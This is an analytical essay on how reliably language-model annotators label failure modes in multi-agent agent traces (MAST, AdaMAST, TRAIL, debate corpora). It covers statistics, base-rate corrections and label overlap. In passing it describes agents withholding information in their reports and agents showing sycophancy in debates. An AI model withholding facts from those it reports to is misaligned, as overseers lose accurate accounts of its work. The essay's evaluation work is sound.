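Asking a model about all the failure modes at once can work better than asking about each one separately. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a large collection of agent tests, sorts failures under twelve headings. The developers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each run and choose up to three headings, citing evidence for each. Making a separate yes-or-no call for each heading gave worse results, despite using twelve times as many calls. The developers also needed 14 rounds of prompt tuning, so a model's first answers to a new taxonomy may be a poor guide to what it can do.

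Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues found a related problem while testing AdaMAST, which creates a separate taxonomy for each system. They had models predict whether a run had succeeded. When a model first had to check the run against every code in the taxonomy, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. The model found real flaws and then predicted failure even for runs that had recovered from them. MAST's annotator doesn't predict outcomes, but a long checklist could also lead it to report flaws that a person would consider too minor to label.

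### What 94% accuracy means

Cemri, Pan and colleagues compared o1's labels with human labels on held-out traces from their agreement study. Recall is the share of the failure modes people marked present that o1 also marked. Precision is the share of o1's "yes" answers that matched the human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
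| Without labeled examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| With labeled examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

The examples clearly helped, perhaps because they conveyed conventions that the definitions left out. Even with the examples, o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failure modes that people had marked.

Absent modes inflate accuracy, just as they inflate raw agreement between people. The other figures make it possible to work out how often a mode was present. Let $\pi$ be the share of decisions for which the human label is "present", $r$ the recall and $p$ the precision. Every error is either a missed label or a false one, so

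$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi(1-r) + \pi r\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With examples, this gives $0.06 \approx \pi(0.230 + 0.154)$, so $\pi$ is about 0.156. The figures without examples give 0.164. About 16% of the decisions were therefore positive, or a little over two modes per trace. An annotator that always answered "absent" would be right about 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The published 94% is ten points higher than that, and the 89% without examples is only five points higher.

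This base rate also reproduces both published kappas, so the figures are consistent with each other, but they probably come from very few traces. The three main rounds of the agreement study covered 15 traces, which would contain about 33 positive labels. A recall of 0.77 measured on 33 labels has a margin of error of about 14 points. The test may have been even smaller, since 10 correct positive labels, 3 missed and 2 false among the 84 decisions for six traces would give exactly the scores published for the prompt with examples.

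*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, applies MAST to its own failed runs and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary failure mode. It cites MAST's 94% for reference, but the two numbers come from different tasks. An annotator could score 84% on MAST's task by always answering "absent", which isn't possible when choosing one primary mode out of fourteen. The 87.5% may therefore be the more impressive result, unless a few modes account for most of the primary labels.

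### Correcting a percentage

A model annotator biases an estimate in two directions. Missed labels lower it and false labels raise it. If a mode truly occurs in a share $\pi$ of traces, and the annotator wrongly marks it in a share $f$ of the traces without it, the share of traces that receive the label is

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

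$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

For o1 with examples, the published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 2.9%. If that rate and the recall of 0.77 applied equally to every mode, the labels would distort common and rare modes differently:

| True share of traces | Share that receive the label | Share of those labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32.5% | 95% |
| 11% | 11% | 77% |
| 2% | 4.4% | 35% |

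The correction recovers the true shares, which are $(0.325 - 0.029)/(0.77 - 0.029) = 0.40$ for the common mode and $(0.044 - 0.029)/(0.77 - 0.029) = 0.02$ for the rare one. In this example, one mode is twenty times as common as the other, but the labels make it look only about seven times as common. An annotator with these error rates would make failures look more evenly spread than they are, which is a reason for caution about the claim that no category of MAST dominates.

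The correction works much better for common modes than for rare ones. If the false-positive rate were between 2% and 4%, the estimate for the common mode would stay between 39% and 41%. The estimate for the rare mode would vary from about 0.5% to 3.2%, a range too wide to be useful.

A single set of error rates does not fit every failure mode. Information withholding, the label for the login failure, makes up 0.85% of MAST's October 2025 labels, or between 1.7% and 2.6% of traces at two or three labels per trace. A false-positive rate of 2.9% would put the label on more traces than that even if no agent withheld information, and the formula would return a negative share. The annotator must therefore apply this label more sparingly than average. It may be very accurate on this mode, or it may rarely use the label and miss most of the cases.

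Overall scores can't distinguish these possibilities. In 100 traces with two cases of information withholding, an annotator would make 1,400 decisions, about 220 of them positive. Missing both cases would lower its recall by less than one percentage point and its accuracy by about 0.14 points, so an annotator could fail to recognize the mode and still score about as well as o1 did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues also warn that similar modes can be confused with one another. If o1 marked a withheld fact as a failure to ask for clarification, it would make one error under each mode, but the total number of labels would stay the same.

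Similar label totals are weak evidence that a model annotates as people do. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which concerns reasoning errors rather than teams of agents, compared a model's labels with human ones in six languages. At an interim stage, the model used a label in 62.1% of cases and people in 58.6%, but kappa was only 0.28 because they had often chosen different cases. The sample consisted of the languages in which the models performed best and, according to the paper, hid a consistent difference between the model and people. A developer who checks a model annotator only on short, easy traces could miss a similar difference.

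### When models agree with each other

AdaMAST uses agreement between models to decide whether a new taxonomy is ready. Four model annotators independently look for errors in five held-out traces, then keep those that at least two of them support. They assign each error to one of AdaMAST's three axes, choose a code for it, and discuss disagreements for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 for the broad areas and a coverage measure is at least 0.70. Otherwise, it merges, adds or redefines codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

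This test is useful for rejecting vague definitions, but it's lenient. The models settle which errors exist before they classify them, so the score probably leaves out much of their disagreement about whether anything went wrong. Kappa from five traces is also noisy, and a taxonomy has up to five chances to pass. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues say that passing shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, and they had people check whether the codes are correct.

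In a comparison with TRAIL's experts, AdaMAST's codes reached a kappa of 0.682, though that figure depends on two generous choices, and TRAIL's own categories reached 0.516. The comparison used the 117 GAIA traces and a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score covers only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. It also counts an area as present if any one of the four models reported it. That rule suits these traces because they contain many errors. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts 570 annotated errors in them, nearly five per trace. The score for AdaMAST's codes fell to 0.500 when two models had to agree and to 0.307 when three did. The paper reporting these scores gives only one figure for TRAIL's own categories, so the advantage of AdaMAST's codes might be smaller or larger under a stricter rule.

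A more careful procedure made the result less fragile. Each model had to cite the passage behind every label, and the panel discussed its answers once. Kappa then reached 0.725 even with two votes required. But the individual models' scores under this procedure also contain the strongest evidence against relying on agreement between models:

| Comparison | Kappa for three broad areas | Kappa for individual categories |
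|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of models | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Between each model and the experts | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

For individual categories, the models agreed with each other about twice as well as they agreed with the experts. Part of the gap arose because the models had discussed their answers with each other, while the experts had worked separately, and because AdaMAST's 29 codes had to be translated into TRAIL's twenty categories for the comparison. Still, a developer who saw only the agreement between models would think the detailed labels were much more reliable than the comparison with the experts suggests.

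A panel of models from different companies scored higher than four copies of GPT-5.4 when one vote was enough (0.682 against 0.625), but lower when two votes were required (0.500 against 0.630) or three (0.307 against 0.563). Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues note the reversal and say that the confidence intervals overlap, but at three votes their published intervals do not. Neither panel had to cite passages, so the comparison might change under the mixed panel's better procedure, which requires citations.

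The four copies also show roughly what happens when a developer runs the same annotator repeatedly. If all four had returned the same labels, their score would have been identical at every threshold. It varied by less than 0.07, so the copies differed, but apparently much less than models from different companies did. Repeated runs can reveal labels that depend on chance, but they will usually repeat a model's consistent misunderstandings.

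### How close models come to human labels

The best scores come from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where small models labeled the failed debates. Its researchers compared these labels with final human labels on 200 debates, using micro-F1. This measure pools all labels and combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct labels, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number missed. The automatic labels scored 0.91 for the six broad categories and 0.84 for the specific ones.

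For pooled labels, F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84 correspond to Jaccard overlaps of about 0.83 and 0.72. The human annotators' labels overlapped with each other's by 0.82 and 0.73. By this rough comparison, the automatic labels matched the final human labels about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

The 0.91, like the human overlap, should be compared with a baseline. A rule that assigned the five most common categories to every debate, without reading any, would score about 0.77 at the rates in the full corpus. The models did considerably better, so their labels contain information about individual debates. The rule would do much worse on the specific labels, which makes the 0.84 more persuasive. Neither score is much evidence of how well the models detect sycophancy, which they found in one of 3,211 debates.

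Human labels are an imperfect standard. Sun and colleagues asked four experts to check a language model's labels for 100 conversations between pairs of agents. The experts agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.398) on whether every claim came from information that an agent had stated. The model's agreement with their majority vote was 0.707. Sun and colleagues suggest that the vote evened out differences in how strict each expert was. That is plausible, but the higher agreement doesn't show that the model was better than a person, because a fifth expert might also have agreed more with the majority than with any one colleague.

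Low agreement between a model and one person is therefore hard to interpret. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* recommends adding a second human annotator. If the two people agree with each other but not with the model, the fault probably lies with the model or its prompt. If the two people also disagree with each other, the category may be unclear. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* treats human-model and human-human agreement separately. Agreement between a person and a model on the name of a failure was 0.72 for cases from the research literature and 0.81 for cases from GitHub. A second person labeled a separate sample without seeing the earlier answers.

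### Long traces and exact locations

TRAIL is a harder test because an annotator has to find each error as well as name it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) explains TRAIL's scores. Location accuracy is the share of expert-marked steps that the model finds, and joint accuracy also requires the right category. Neither score falls when a model reports errors that the experts did not mark, so a model can raise both by reporting more errors. A third score, weighted F1, accounts for false categories.

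According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, none of the six models that TRAIL's developers originally tested had a location accuracy above 0.546, and newer models tested in 2026 did no better when given a whole trace at once. Three of the original models, including o1, which annotated MAST-Data, produced no results for the bug-repair traces because the traces did not fit into their context windows.

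The study's own method splits the trace and evaluates one step at a time with a short, focused prompt. Results improved considerably:

| Traces | Location accuracy | Joint accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require web search and files) | 0.823 | 0.616 | 0.547 |
| SWE-bench (bug repair) | 0.860 | 0.638 | 0.698 |

These results come from the method's own developers, but the size of the gain suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from having to search a long text. Better models alone had not removed that difficulty as of May 2026. However, splitting a trace can make failures in multi-agent systems harder to notice. In the login run, the documentation and the phone agent's incomplete report are in different steps, and each looks unremarkable alone. A method that reads one step at a time would need to carry information between steps to notice the omission.

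Short summaries of the steps do not adequately replace the full text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o only the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces and asked it to locate the error. GPT-4o chose a step within two of the error in 18% of the traces and never chose the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the bug-repair traces. GPT-4o is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones, but the comparison with a blind guess is worth copying.

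### Where human checking is still necessary

The case for model annotation is strongest for large collections and common failures. Without it, researchers would have far fewer labeled traces, and the estimates for individual frameworks would be based on only a few runs each. A developer can also change a definition and relabel everything in a day. The model uses the same instructions for every trace, whereas human annotators get tired and gradually change their standards. In a 1,300-hour project, different people would probably also label different systems.

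A model's errors are harder to average away, because it may make the same one throughout the collection. If o1 tends to accept an agent's account of events, as the supervisor accepted the phone agent's report of bad credentials, it will overlook similar omissions in every framework. More traces would then make the percentage more precise without making it more accurate. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. GPT-4o, which powers most of the agents in MAST's human-labeled traces, comes from the same company as o1, so the annotator may miss some of the same problems the agents miss.

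The most direct remedy is to measure recall and false positives separately for each mode, but for rare modes this requires people to read many traces. Estimating recall to within about 15 percentage points takes roughly 30 true cases. If a mode occurs in 2% of traces, people would have to read about 1,500 traces, nearly all of MAST-Data, to find that many.

Sun and colleagues reduced the work by choosing conversations so that both of the model's possible answers appeared for every question. The same approach would quickly expose false labels in MAST-Data. At its average error rates, o1 would assign about 72 labels for a failure mode that occurs in 2% of the traces. People could check them all in under 60 hours and would find about 47 false. But the roughly eight cases that o1 missed would be among the other 1,570 traces.

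## Overlapping categories and what the percentages count

The published percentages for MAST-Data would be easy to misread even if o1 had labeled every trace correctly. In MAST, one trace can receive several failure-mode labels, so each mode's percentage depends partly on how many other labels the traces received.

### Why one run gets several labels

An annotator has many chances to find something wrong in a run, because agents usually keep working after a mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes how a debate might start with misused evidence, continue with weak objections and end with the agents agreeing too early. Likewise, a run in which a verifier lets an error through should have at least two MAST labels.

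The annotation procedure also affects the number of labels. In the debate study, each debate had three to eight tags, and a model gave each tag exactly one specific label. The 3,211 debates received 15,087 labels, or about 4.7 each. A prompt for only one or two tags per debate would have produced fewer labels.

### Shares of labels and shares of runs

MAST's fourteen percentages add up to 100.05% in the October 2025 version and 100.01% in the April version. Cemri and colleagues describe the October figures as the "prevalence" of each mode in 1,642 traces, which sounds like the share of traces that had it. Shares of traces would add up to about 100% only if traces had an average of about one label each.

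The paper's counts show that a run can have more than one label. For 400 of the traces, in which ChatDev and MetaGPT ran on the open models Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, the paper gives the number of runs with each failure mode. Those counts add up to 1,887 labels, more than the 1,642 that the whole collection would have at one label per run. The published percentages must therefore be shares of labels.

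If $c_k$ of $N$ runs have mode $k$, its share of labels $s_k$ and its share of runs $q_k$ are

$$s_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad q_k = \frac{c_k}{N} = m\,s_k,$$

where $m$ is the average number of labels per run. At two to three labels per run, step repetition's 15.7% of labels would mean that it occurred in 31% to 47% of runs. Even this would not be a share of failed runs, because MAST-Data also includes runs that succeeded.

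Shares of labels are especially misleading for comparing systems. Step repetition occurred in 96 of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and in 97 of 100 with CodeLlama. It made up 33% of the labels with Qwen2.5-Coder but only 12% with CodeLlama, because the CodeLlama runs had about eight labels each and the Qwen2.5-Coder runs about three. A developer comparing these shares would think CodeLlama had largely avoided a problem that affected nearly every run.

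The paper also uses a third unit, labels per run. On a set of school mathematics problems, AG2 received 1.33 misalignment labels per run, which can't be a share of runs because it exceeds 1. But readers could easily mistake its 0.53 system design labels per run for 53% of runs.

Within one dataset, shares of labels and shares of runs put the fourteen modes in the same order, because $m$ is the same for all of them. The order can change when modes are grouped into categories, since a run with three system design modes adds three labels to the category but only one run. Here is an invented example with ten runs:

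| Runs | System design labels in each | Misalignment labels in each | Verification labels in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

System design has the most labels, 12 of the 25, but its problems occur in the fewest runs, 4. Verification has 7 labels across 7 runs, and misalignment has 6 labels across 6 runs.

In the debate corpus, the order of two categories depends on whether one counts debates or labels. Failures in using tools and evidence occur in slightly more debates than failures of reasoning (1,430 against 1,390), but failures of reasoning have slightly more labels (1,789 against 1,709). The choice of unit has a much larger effect on failures of recovery, which occur in 94.9% of the debates but make up 34% of the labels.

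### Three kinds of overlap

Two labels can appear on the same run because they describe the same behavior, because two separate behaviors happened, or because one failure led to the other.

An example in MAST's appendix has two labels for what looks like one lapse. The problem was to find how long a painter needed to finish a 12-room job at 7 hours per room, with 5 rooms already painted. One agent answered 14 hours. It then reviewed another agent's solution, agreed that the answer was 49, and still gave 14 as its final answer. Cemri and colleagues label this as both ignoring another agent's input and incorrect verification, but both labels describe the agent's failure to compare 49 with its own 14.

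The same behavior can also get different labels in different runs. In three of the appendix's HyperAgent examples, the Navigator works out a fix but does not pass it to the Planner. Information withholding would fit all three, but only one of the two matplotlib runs has that label, and the pylint run is labeled reasoning-action mismatch instead. The labels may include only the modes each example was chosen to illustrate. Even so, o1's prompt contained human-labeled examples, and if these runs were among them, o1 may have learned to label the behavior inconsistently.

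MetaGPT's chess program had two problems, missing rules and weak tests. Either could have occurred without the other, so both labels are useful.

A HyperAgent run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, suggests how one failure could lead to another. An agent found that the lightgbm package was missing and replaced it with a model that was already available. It later told the Planner that the team still needed to install lightgbm, as if the replacement had never happened. Cemri and colleagues label this "loss of conversation history". If the Planner had then ordered the same work again, the run would also have had "step repetition", and keeping the history could have prevented both failures.

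The AppWorld login could involve all three kinds of overlap. The phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for it. These are separate omissions, but the first may have led to the second, because nothing in the phone agent's report suggested that the format was the problem. An annotator could also give the supervisor's inadequate response a second label, ignoring the phone agent's input, since the supervisor barely took account of the report that the credentials were wrong. Cemri and colleagues use only the withholding label, but an annotator could defend using all three.

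Overlap is common even when annotators concentrate on one point in a run. In a study by Luan and colleagues, annotators found the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error, then marked every category that the evidence at that step supported. They marked an average of 2.77 of the four categories for each of the 536 failed runs. Long runs with many unrelated mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the overlap in that study.

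### Whether low correlations mean clear boundaries

The correlations between MAST's three categories range from 0.17 to 0.32. Cemri and colleagues take these low values as a sign that the categories capture different aspects of failure with limited overlap. The highest correlation between two individual failure modes is 0.63.

For two yes-or-no labels that occur in shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the runs, and together in a share $p_{AB}$, the correlation is

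$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

A value of 1 means the labels always occur in the same runs, and 0 means they occur together as often as expected by chance.

Two failure modes can have a low correlation even when the boundary between them is unclear. Suppose that an agent keeps a solution to itself in 20 of 100 runs, and that an annotator who can't tell the definitions apart marks ten of those runs as information withholding and the other ten as reasoning-action mismatch. The labels never occur together, so their correlation is −0.11, which makes the modes look distinct even though the annotator split the runs arbitrarily.

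Another reason rare modes have low correlations is that a rare mode cannot correlate strongly with a much more common one. Assuming two labels per run, MAST's shares imply that withholding occurs in roughly 2% of runs and failure to ask in roughly 14%. At those rates, their correlation could not exceed about 0.35, even if every run with withholding also had a failure to ask.

Two failure modes can be highly correlated without being hard to tell apart. In 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama, task derailment occurred in 76 and loss of history in 46. Neither occurred in 100 MetaGPT runs with Qwen2.5-Coder. Pooling the two sets would give a correlation of about 0.43 even if the modes were unrelated within each set, because one set had far more failures. Some of MAST's positive correlations may come from mixing strong and weak systems.

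Most of the labels also came from o1, which Cemri and colleagues warn may conflate similar modes. This could raise the correlations if o1 marked both modes whenever a shared symptom appeared, or lower them if it marked only one.

A better test would be to see which modes annotators confuse when they label the same trace. Cemri and colleagues released 21 traces, each labeled by three people, which might be enough for common modes but not for rare ones.

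Two kinds of failure can also overlap heavily with little correlation between them. In the debate corpus, failures of consensus and recovery occur together in 78.6% of debates. Both are so common that chance alone would produce about 79.1%, so their correlation is close to zero. All four pairs listed in *Understanding Communication Failures* occur together about as often as expected by chance, or slightly less. Their high overlap is therefore not evidence of a link, although the paper interprets it as a sign that recovery is entangled with other kinds of failure.

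### Which failure comes first

The order of failures is better evidence about whether one leads to another. The debate researchers recorded the round in which each error first appeared, then calculated how often a second error followed. They divided that rate by how often the second error appeared after the same round in debates without the first, and called the ratio "lift". The comparison rates below are calculated from the published figures.

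| Earlier error | Later error | Rate after the earlier error | Comparison rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Tool result ignored | 11.6% | 4.2% | 2.79 |
| Tool result ignored | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 51.6% | 1.37 |
| Premature consensus | Correction ignored | 16.5% | 10.2% | 1.62 |
| Correction ignored | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 49.5% | 1.22 |

Agents were 2.79 times as likely to ignore a tool result later if they had already reached a premature consensus. This is plausible, because a group that thinks it has the answer has less reason to look at new evidence. When the ignored tool result came first, the ratio for later premature consensus was smaller, but the difference was larger in percentage points, about 19 rather than 7. Premature consensus was so common in the comparison debates that its ratio could not have exceeded 1.94. The figures therefore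 don't establish that premature consensus affects the use of evidence more than ignoring evidence affects consensus.

The two most common specific labels are premature consensus and persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a flawed interpretation after a correction. They often occur in the same debate, but their lift is close to 1, so the presence of one barely changes the chance that the other appears too. They may be separate results of a hard question, or they may be two descriptions of a group that settled on the wrong interpretation.

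The researchers say that these patterns do not establish causality. Tool access could also account for part of the 2.79, because the comparison matched debates by round and length but apparently not by tool access. Agents can ignore a tool result only if they have tools, and failed debates with tools had a higher proportion of consensus errors.

### Ways of handling the overlap

The simplest remedy is to give each run one primary label, so that the percentages add up to 100% and each one is a share of runs. But this discards a lot of information, as the labels from Luan and colleagues show:

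| Category | Runs with it as the primary label | Runs with it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved runtime condition | 203 | 289 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | 139 | 466 |
| Task-constraint violation | 125 | 439 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 69 | 288 |

Unresolved conditions are the most common primary label but only the third most common problem overall. Counting only the primary labels would miss 72% of the runs in which agents broke a constraint. Agreement was only slightly higher on the primary label (a kappa of 0.62) than on the full set of categories (0.57). The primary label is still useful to a developer who can make only one repair per run, because Luan and colleagues defined it as the best-supported signal for intervention, not as the failure's only root cause.

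A decision tree can separate modes that have similar symptoms. Cemri and colleagues note that missing information can result from withholding, loss of history or ignored input. An annotator could first check whether the agent that had the information sent it. If it didn't, the label is withholding. If it did, but the message never reached the other agent's context, the label is loss of history. If the other agent received the message but did not use it, the label is ignored input.

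A decision tree that first checked whether an agent had withheld information would label the failed login "information withholding", but the label would be different if the tree first checked whether an agent had failed to ask for clarification. The order of the questions would therefore affect the totals, and a developer might mistake that effect for a fact about the systems.

The debate researchers used similar rules to divide premature consensus into four subtypes. Their prompt told the model to choose the dominant mechanism for each tag and did not allow "mixed" as an answer. Each tag therefore has only one subtype, but some debates had several tags for premature consensus and were counted more than once, so the four subtypes add up to 2,144 cases in 1,913 debates.

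Another option is to give each run one vote and divide it equally among the run's labels. Applied to the ten invented runs, this produces a third ranking:

| Category | Share of labels | Share of runs | Share of divided votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 48% | 40% | 32.5% |
| Misalignment | 24% | 60% | 40% |
| Verification | 28% | 70% | 27.5% |

Dividing each run's vote among its labels prevents a run with many labels from dominating the total, but it treats those labels as equally important. A failure mode also loses weight whenever an annotator finds another problem in the same run. Annotators could choose unequal weights, but they would then have to agree on the weights as well as the labels.

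For MAST-Data, it is probably best to keep the overlap and report the share of runs with each failure mode, along with the average number of labels per run. Both can be calculated from the existing yes-or-no labels, and the share for one mode doesn't change when an annotator marks other modes more freely. The percentages would add up to more than 100%, so they would be awkward to show in a pie chart, but they would be easier to interpret for a developer who wants to know how many runs a problem affected.

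Percentages of runs can't show whether two labels describe the same behavior. To check that, annotators would have to record the passage that led them to assign each label, as TRAIL's annotators did. If they repeatedly cited the same passage for two failure modes, those modes would be good candidates for merging or for clearer definitions.

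## How the distribution changes with framework, model and task

MAST's percentages would be easier to interpret if they counted runs instead of labels, but they would still describe only the runs they were calculated from. MAST-Data combines seven frameworks, six models and several kinds of task, and failures differ so much between these groups that the average fits few of them. The most useful evidence on why they differ comes from comparing runs that differ in only one respect.

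### Two frameworks on the same tasks

Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks, first with Qwen2.5-Coder and then with CodeLlama, an older and much smaller open model. Their counts give these shares of labels:

| Model | Framework | Labels per run | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | ChatDev | 2.9 | 78% | 12% | 10% |
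| Qwen2.5-Coder | MetaGPT | 2.1 | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| CodeLlama | ChatDev | 8.0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| CodeLlama | MetaGPT | 5.8 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev and MetaGPT have almost opposite failure profiles, and a few modes account for most of the difference. ChatDev's agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 runs and repeated steps in 96, compared with 3 and 35 for MetaGPT. MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev.

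The way the frameworks organize work probably explains much of this. ChatDev divides a project into subtasks, and in each one two agents talk until either writes a set phrase that marks the subtask as complete. If neither does, they keep talking and are likely to repeat themselves. MetaGPT's agents mostly pass documents from one to the next, so they have fewer chances to repeat themselves. However, a label that applies to 94 of 100 runs may also reflect a harmless part of the framework's normal operation. For example, o1, the model that assigned the labels, could have mistaken ChatDev's scheduled reviews for repeated steps.

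Cemri and colleagues also compared the two frameworks using GPT-4o. The table shows how many labels MetaGPT received relative to ChatDev with each model.

| Model in both frameworks | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60–68% fewer | 60–68% fewer | 1.56 times as many |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 78% fewer | 6% fewer | 4.5 times as many |
| CodeLlama | 16% fewer | 50% fewer | 15% fewer |

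MetaGPT had fewer system design failures than ChatDev with all three models. It had more verification failures with two of them but not with CodeLlama, so a framework's mix of failures depends partly on the model it uses. CodeLlama repeated steps in 97 ChatDev runs and 99 MetaGPT runs, so the framework's design could make little difference.

The profiles of three other systems come from only 30 runs each. AppWorld often terminated too early, perhaps because its supervisor has no predefined workflow to show when the task is finished. OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent's main problems were repeated steps and incorrect verification. Of the three, only OpenManus used the same tasks and model as the GPT-4o runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT in this sample, so the profiles of AppWorld and HyperAgent reflect a combination of framework, model and task. A failure mode found in 30% of 30 runs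 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

### Changing the model

Replacing Qwen2.5-Coder with CodeLlama multiplied the number of failure labels by 2.7 in both frameworks. In MetaGPT, system design labels rose from 51 to 304. Verification labels barely changed, from 130 to 137, so their share of all labels fell from 61% to 24%.

In ChatDev, by contrast, verification labels rose from 29 to 161. Plausibly, MetaGPT checks too little whichever model it uses, whereas ChatDev checks more, but how well it checks depends on the model.

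Loss of conversation history rose from 1 ChatDev run to 46, and from no MetaGPT runs to 23. This is surprising because the definition concerns messages that drop out of the context, and the software was the same. CodeLlama may have produced long, repetitive conversations that exceeded its context window. Or o1 may have applied the label when CodeLlama overlooked messages it had received.

Cemri and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT. The system had 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude, and substantially fewer misalignment failures, but only slightly fewer verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions or at working with other agents in this setup.

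A newer model does not always fail less often in a given framework. In MetaGPT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed more often than GPT-4o, which is older. MetaGPT's prompts may suit GPT-4o better. o1, which identified the failures, could also have widened the gap by overlooking more of GPT-4o's mistakes, since OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-4o.

### Changing the task

MAST's main evidence on tasks comes from AG2. The table shows the average number of labels per run on three benchmarks.

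| Benchmark | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge questions) | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 3.07 |

These figures partly conflict with the paper's text, in which Cemri and colleagues write that GSM had far fewer misalignment and system design failures than the other benchmarks. The table does show far fewer system design failures on GSM, but misalignment is highest there. A misprint of 1.33 for 0.33 would explain this, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

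It is also unclear which models were used. The table lists GPT-4o for all three benchmarks, but the paper's inventory of runs lists it only for OlympiadBench. The inventory lists GPT-4o-mini for MMLU, and for GSM it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 193 runs and GPT-4 for 30. Total failures do rise with difficulty, as Cemri and colleagues say, but if the inventory is right, the model changed along with the task.

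In the debate corpus, the types of failure vary with the task. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculation or representation errors occurred in 25.9% of failed debates on financial questions and 2.7% of those on other tasks. Missed edge cases occurred in 27.9% of failures on LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems, and 3.0% of failures on other tasks. These differences are unsurprising because some tasks, such as debates about ethics, involve little calculation.

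Discussion improved accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking facts from several sources, but reduced it on ethical judgments. The initial majority was right in 41% of HotpotQA debates and the final answer in 61%, while accuracy on ethical judgments fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. In many of the HotpotQA debates, agents had access to evidence that could settle a disagreement. Agents debating ethics could do little more than try to persuade each other, which may be why they more often abandoned a correct answer.

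The taxonomies that AdaMAST created for six domains share few codes, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues found only moderate overlap, 0.47 on average, even among system-level codes, which might be expected to recur everywhere. The taxonomies for science questions and a simulated marketplace had identical system-level codes, while those for competitive programming and a reading test had none in common. Each of these lists has only four to ten codes, so a few differences in naming can change the overlap considerably.

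### Controlled comparisons of debates

The debate study provides better evidence about individual design choices because it ran different configurations on the same questions. It compared pairs of configurations that differed in one factor, question by question, and corrected for the 252 statistical tests.

Retrieval had the largest effect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue together, it reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, a drop of 38 points (95% confidence interval 33 to 44). According to the paper's accuracy figures, failures fell from about 65% to 24% on HotpotQA and from 85% to 49% on MuSiQue.

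Both sets require facts that the agents may not know, so retrieval could supply missing information. It may have helped much less on medical questions. Teams of three and five agents answered 65% and 63% of these correctly without tools, and both answered 64% correctly with textbook retrieval and assigned roles. This evidence is weaker because the roles changed along with the retrieval, but it suggests that before adding retrieval, a developer should check whether missing information is causing the failures.

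Failed debates with retrieval tools had a higher proportion of consensus errors than those without, even though retrieval made such errors less common overall. An error's share of failures can therefore be misleading. Suppose that consensus errors occur in 80% of failures without retrieval and 95% with it. At the measured failure rates, they would affect about 60% of all debates without retrieval but only 35% with it.

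Increasing a team from three to seven agents had no significant effect on the failure rate. Across ten settings with published results for both sizes, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, though changes in individual settings ranged from −15 to +12 points.

The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they recovered less often after an agent had declined to answer. They were also more likely to override a correct minority, which happened in 17.7% of debates with seven agents and 11.4% with three. Some of that increase is probably because a larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right answer. But correct minorities also brought the group to the right answer less often, in 2.5% of debates with seven agents and 7.9% with three. The minority figures combine different tasks, not all of which included debates with seven agents.

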